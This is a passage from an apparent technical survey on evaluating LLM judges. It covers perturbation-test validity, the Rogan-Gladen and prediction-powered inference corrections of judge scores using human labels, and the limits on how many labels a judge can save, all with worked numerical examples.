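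The second phase compares the judge's quality estimates with estimates based on human grades. One measure compares the quality gap between the best-graded and worst-graded answers, and the other compares the two overall distributions.

GPT-4o's grades for the factual consistency of summaries show why the phases are separate. It easily passed the first phase, with values of 0.05 and 0.91, but the gap between its best-graded and worst-graded summaries was 1.89 times the human gap. Its grading was therefore stable, but its standard differed from the experts'. The comparison is limited because the experts had given most of these summaries the top grade.

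None of the seven judges passed the first phase on every criterion. More detailed instructions often helped. When GPT-4o judged the naturalness of dialogue, they cut its inconsistency from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the figure to 0.01. The same request made GPT-4o mini less consistent.

The measures have limits. If a typo made a judge lower every grade by one point, the judge would still look perfectly consistent, because answers that had shared a grade would still share one. Low marginal reliability may also come from the grading scale, though Choi and colleagues interpret it as a basic limitation of the model. All seven judges failed when grading whether dialogue was understandable, a criterion with only two possible grades. On three other criteria, switching from three grades to five raised reliability to at least 0.90 in nearly every case.

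The second phase compares distributions without matching individual answers. A judge could rank the answers in the opposite order from humans and still have a similar distribution, so a team also needs an item-level comparison.

### Whether the alteration did what it should

Every perturbation test assumes that the alteration had the intended effect. *BabelJudge* (2026), for example, pairs good answers with damaged copies and treats the original as the correct choice, which works only if the copy is worse. Models usually make the alterations and often check them too.

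Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, measured how often this assumption holds. SANE is a tool in which an AI agent reads a judge's grading criterion and designs tests for it. One of its toxicity tests adds a belittling remark without any swear words, which shouldn't lower the toxicity score. Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with RAND's harness on five criteria, using Claude Opus 5 to write the tests for both:

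| Condition | SANE | RAND's harness |
|---|---|---|
| The test suits the criterion | 81% | 71% |
| If so, the new text makes the intended change | 71% | 86% |
| If so, the expected effect on the score applies | 99% | 99% |
| All three hold | 57% | 61% |

About four in ten automatic tests were therefore invalid. In some, the type of change didn't suit the criterion. For instance, adding relevant detail should lower a score for conciseness but may raise one for coverage. In others, the model didn't make the requested change. If 29 of 100 tests meant to damage an answer leave it intact, a perfect judge will detect damage in only 71, and the tester will wrongly count the other 29 as the judge's errors.

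These percentages are uncertain, because three votes from GPT-5.2 decided which tests were valid, with no human check. People can catch some of the failures. RAND's reviewers changed 14 of the 16 AgentHarm transcripts that were supposed to break the rubric, partly because GPT-4o's safety training limited what it would write. They found nothing to edit in the other three benchmarks.

After removing the invalid tests, Ludwick and Hsiao checked whether the remaining ones could identify good judges. They ranked 11 judges by how many faithfulness tests each passed, then compared the ranking with the judges' performance on FaithBench, a set of summaries with human labels. The rank correlation was 0.85 for SANE and 0.10 for RAND's harness. SANE's result is good evidence that altered answers can help a team choose a judge without labelling its own data. The comparison between the two tools is less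 certain, because Ludwick and Hsiao were testing their own tool, turned off the human review in RAND's, and had 165 valid tests from SANE but only 55 from RAND's. With only 11 judges, the 95% confidence intervals are also wide, roughly 0.5 to 0.96 for SANE and −0.5 to 0.7 for RAND's harness.

### Which faults matter most

Even when the alterations are valid, a judge can pass by detecting every fault and still weigh the faults badly. Suppose it takes one point off a clinical note for a dangerous dose and three points off for a missing heading. Both scores fall, so the judge passes both tests, but it would rank the note with the dangerous dose above the one with the missing heading. Hassell and colleagues warn that a judge can be stable under every change they test and still apply the wrong rubric.

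A team can check this with a small number of human labels by showing people pairs of damaged notes, asking which is worse, and seeing whether the judge gives that note the lower grade.

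## Correcting a judge's scores with a small human-labelled sample

Human labels show whether a judge is good enough and how often it makes each kind of mistake. A team can use those error rates to correct the judge's scores. Kaleidoscope uses its human labels to accept or reject a judge, but a team could also use the same labels to adjust the judge's scores.

### Why the raw score is biased

Suppose a judge marks each answer as good or bad. Its sensitivity is the share of the answers people approve that it also approves. Its specificity is the share of the answers people reject that it also rejects. Youden's J combines the two:

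J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses or always gives the same verdict.

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6. If people would approve 667 of 1,000 answers, the judge approves 600 of those and 100 of the 333 bad ones. It therefore reports a score of 70%, when the true score is about 67%. In general, if people would approve a share θ of the answers, the judge approves on average

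p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) = (1 − specificity) + J × θ

| Share people would approve | Share this judge approves |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

This judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, and its two kinds of mistake cancel out only when a model's true score is 75%. Gaps between models also shrink by the factor J. Judging more answers doesn't remove these errors, because they bias the average.

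### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to LLM judges. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, treating its human labels as the truth. The correction requires J to be above 0.

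In the example, the corrected score is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.667. Its uncertainty comes from the judged answers and from both error rates:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

Here *n* is the number of judged answers, m₀ is the number of labelled answers that people rejected, and m₁ is the number they approved. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labels of each kind, the variance is (0.00021 + 0.00023 + 0.00040)/0.36 = 0.0023. The 95% interval therefore extends about 9.5 percentage points either side of the estimate.

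The raw score's interval is only about 3 points either way (67.2% to 72.8%), but it does not contain the true score. The corrected interval is wide mainly because the team has so few human labels. Even with unlimited judged answers, it would still be about 8 points either way.

Lee and colleagues use a slightly adjusted interval that works better with small samples. They simulated a judge with these error rates at 21 true scores from 0% to 100%, with 10,000 repetitions each. The adjusted interval contained the true score about 95% of the time. The raw score's interval almost never did, except near the true score at which the judge's mistakes cancel out.

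They also write that about 200 labels can bring the total length of the interval below 10 points. But in that example the judge approves 30% of the answers, the same share it would approve if every answer were bad. The corrected score is therefore zero, and the lower half of the interval is cut off at zero. In the example where the judge approves 70%, an interval that short takes about 540 labels, even with unlimited judged answers.

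Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on real votes. They used Chatbot Arena comparisons for six models from 2023, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes kept for calibration. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to rank models of similar quality.

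### When human labels alone are better

A team with 200 human labels could ignore the judge and report the share of those answers that people approved. In the example, this gives an interval of about 6.5 points either way. Correcting the judge's scores gives a wider interval, 9.5 points either way, even though the judge graded five times as many answers.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is the better choice. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, and the true score must not be too close to 0% or 100%. With both at 90%, the corrected judge is better if the true score is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena votes met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

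*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is low enough to pass. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. The judge would then flag 0.90 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 30% of the answers from a model at the limit. To keep the risk of passing a bad model at 5%, the test requires the flagged share to be below 30% by a margin that depends on how well the team knows the judge's error rates.

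| What the team has | Highest estimated failure rate that passes |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels, no judge | 17.9% |
| 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers | 18.8% |
| 10,000 judged answers and exact error rates | 24.1% |

These figures follow from the paper's formula. Feng and colleagues call the difference between the last two cases the Oracle Gap. In this example, the judge is good enough to help, but estimating its error rates from 100 labels removes most of the benefit.

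In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of it. They estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within ranges that the labels make plausible. This can add a small bias while reducing random error. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% in a version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

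### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels differently. It starts with the judge's average score on many answers and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled answers

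If the judge approves 70% of the unlabelled answers, but its approval rate is 5 points higher than people's on the labelled ones, the corrected estimate is 65%. This estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the same kind of answers. But with a poor judge, it can be noisier than an estimate from the human labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ. For an average score, the formula is

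estimate = human average on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best λ is

λ = covariance of human and judge labels / [(1 + n/N) × variance of judge labels]

where *n* answers have human labels and *N* have only the judge's.

Suppose people approve 67% of 200 labelled answers, and the judge approves 72% of the same answers but only 70% of 1,000 others. The labelled sample seems to contain slightly better answers than usual, so the human average should be lowered slightly. With the error rates from the earlier example, the best λ is about 0.53, and the estimate is 67% + 0.53 × (70% − 72%) = 65.9%, with an interval of about 5.4 points either way.

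| | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval in the example, with 200 labels | ±9.5 points | ±5.4 points | ±6.5 points |
| What must match between labelled and judged answers | the judge's sensitivity and specificity | the mix of answers and the judge's behaviour | the mix of answers |
| What happens if the judge is useless | the interval becomes enormous | it falls back on the human labels | no effect |
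| Labels for a new model | can reuse old ones if the error rates still hold | needs new ones | needs new ones |

PPI++ is more precise here, but Rogan-Gladen can use labels from a different mix of good and bad answers. Suppose the labelled answers came from an older model, and people approved only half of them. The same judge would approve 60% of those answers, so ordinary PPI would subtract 10 points from the judge's 70% for the new model and report 60%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 67%, because the judge's error rates haven't changed. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, Rogan-Gladen was the only one of five estimators to stay unbiased when the mix changed.

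### Reusing one calibration set for several models

Error rates measured on one model's labelled answers may not apply to later models. A judge that favours long answers, or answers from its own model family, will have a different sensitivity and specificity for different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing one model's error rates for the others can make the corrected scores badly wrong.

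When two models share a calibration set, the specificity cancels out, and the corrected difference between them is

(p_A − p_B) / J

If J is above 0, dividing by it can only make the raw difference larger. So if the wrong model leads on the raw scores, it still leads after the shared correction, by a larger margin.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose answer key gives the true scores. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions and gave their reasoning. The judges saw this reasoning without the final answer letter and had to decide whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration.

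In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is close to guessing. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, had J values of 0.53 and 0.18. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but most of the estimates didn't show this:

| Method | Gemma 3's lead in points, judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +4.8 |
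| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate much worse, and its interval was far from the true value. Separate labels removed the false confidence, but J was so low for Gemma that the result was useless. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated its lead. The overstatement may be due to chance in which questions were chosen for calibration, since PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels when the judge is this poor, and Fiedler used only one split.

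Both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers but almost none of Qwen's. Because two different judges did this at the same rate, the cause is probably how Gemma wrote its reasoning. A model can also choose the correct letter after incomplete reasoning, so some of these apparent mistakes may reflect the difference between the judges' task and the answer key.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, along with ΔJ, the difference in J between the models, all with confidence intervals. In biology, the intervals for ΔJ were clearly below zero for both judges, which would have given a team reason not to share the calibration set. However, the check needs human labels for every model, which removes much of the saving expected from sharing.

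Passing the check doesn't make sharing safe. In maths, the two models were almost tied, with a true difference of 0.3 points. J was 0.40 and 0.52 with Mistral Large as judge, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. If model A's score is corrected with model B's error rates, the bias is

[θ_A × (sens_A − sens_B) − (1 − θ_A) × (spec_A − spec_B)] / J_B

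so even a small mismatch can matter more than a small difference between models.

A judge can also get the difference between two models right by luck. In law, Mistral Large's raw scores were 72% for Gemma and 70% for Qwen, while the true scores were 33% and 31%. Both scores were 39 points too high, so the errors cancelled almost exactly, and a team that saw only the difference would have thought the judge was very accurate.

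PPI++ with each model's own labels was the most dependable method across the four subjects Fiedler tested. When J is low or differs between models, he recommends making a weaker claim instead of searching for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much any correction could achieve. For good-or-bad labels, they proved that even with unlimited judged answers, each human label can do the work of at most

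1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. The limit covers every unbiased method that labels a random sample of answers, and PPI++ with the best λ reaches it. In the running example ρ² is 0.38, so 200 labels can do the work of at most about 320.

Their main result applies to judges that are no better than the model they judge. If the judge agrees with people on at least half of the model's answers, but its agreement rate is no higher than the model's accuracy, ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at most double the effective number of human labels.

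For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. The judge catches all 100 errors but also rejects 100 correct answers, so it agrees with the answer key 90% of the time, but half of its rejections are wrong. ρ² is 0.44, so correcting the judge's scores with 100 human labels gives an estimate as precise as 180 human labels would give alone.

High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If people approve 95% of a model's answers, a judge that approves 95% at random will agree with them 90.5% of the time. Its average score is also correct, but it saves no labels because its verdicts carry no information about which answers are good.

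The doubling limit holds only if judging is about as hard as doing the task. Checking a proof or code can be much easier than writing it, and using a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could have the same effect as having up to four times as many human labels. Dorner and colleagues also considered judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. These did somewhat better, but a version of the same limit applies for PPI.

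In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, with models from 2023 and 2024, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts was often well below two and exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Xu and Sun also note that the improvement from PPI++ is often small or negligible in practice.

Some of that weakness may come from averaging good and bad verdicts. A judge could be helpful on coding prompts but misleading on poetry, so its overall correlation is near zero and PPI++ gives the judge almost no weight. Xu and Sun therefore developed a filtered version that uses the judge only on kinds of prompt where its predictions are informative. The estimate stays unbiased because the filter applies equally to the labelled and unlabelled answers.

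A modest gain can still be worth having when experts are expensive. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) adapted PPI++ to product search, where the score is the share of the top results that are relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about what 48 human-labelled queries would achieve without the judge. The verdicts on 60,000 queries cost $946, but 3,000 queries worked almost as well. Judging more than about 100 items per human label added little.

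Divekar also used the method to choose between three versions of a live search system, with 100 human labels and 8,400 judged items. The judge's raw scores were too high for all three and couldn't separate them. The version ranked first by the corrected scores, which did separate them, increased daily sales by about 4% in a live test.

### Ranking many models

Correcting a ranking is harder because a bias can favour some models over others. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) points out that a judge's verdicts alone can't show whether longer answers win because they are better or because the judge is biased towards length, so any correction without labels has to assume one or the other. A team can test the assumption by collecting a few trusted labels for each judge and task, or by showing the judge different versions of the same content. Among 15 judges, the preference for length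 was strong in cheap ones and absent in the most advanced, so a correction that helps with one judge could do harm with another.

Public voting sites often show some pairs of models more than others, such as pairs that include new or top-ranked models, and they choose the pairs partly based on earlier votes. Standard PPI assumes that this doesn't happen. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces PP-Rank to deal with this problem.

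PP-Rank weights each vote by the inverse of the chance that the site would show that pair of models. A vote on a pair with a 2% chance counts five times as much as one on a pair with a 10% chance. PP-Rank then adds the judge's predictions for prompts without votes, corrects them with the human votes, and computes Bradley-Terry ratings. It can also give the judge a different weight for each pair, so a judge that is poor at comparing two models has little influence on the result for that pair.

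Human votes are scarce enough to leave rankings uncertain. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's maths leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on ten models with 10,000 simulated votes and a judge's predictions for another 30,000 prompts. Compared with using the votes alone, PP-Rank reduced the mean squared error of the ratings by 36%, roughly as much as collecting 56% more votes would. It recovered the exact ranking in 36% of trials, up from 29%. When the site concentrated on the leading models, PPI++ produced intervals that should have contained the true difference between two models 90% of the time, but in the worst case they almost never did.

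The votes in this test came from a reward model, and the judge was an average of ten LLM judges. Those judges may agree with a reward model much more than with real voters, so the gains on a public site could be far smaller.

In a second simulation, PP-Rank used the judge's predictions to show expensive models less often. This cut the cost of running the models by 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with a mediocre one and 0.2% with a useless one, while keeping the ratings about as precise. Sargent and colleagues also proved that when people's preferences vary, a site can't stop collecting votes on a pair of models and still estimate that pair's win rate with the usual precision.
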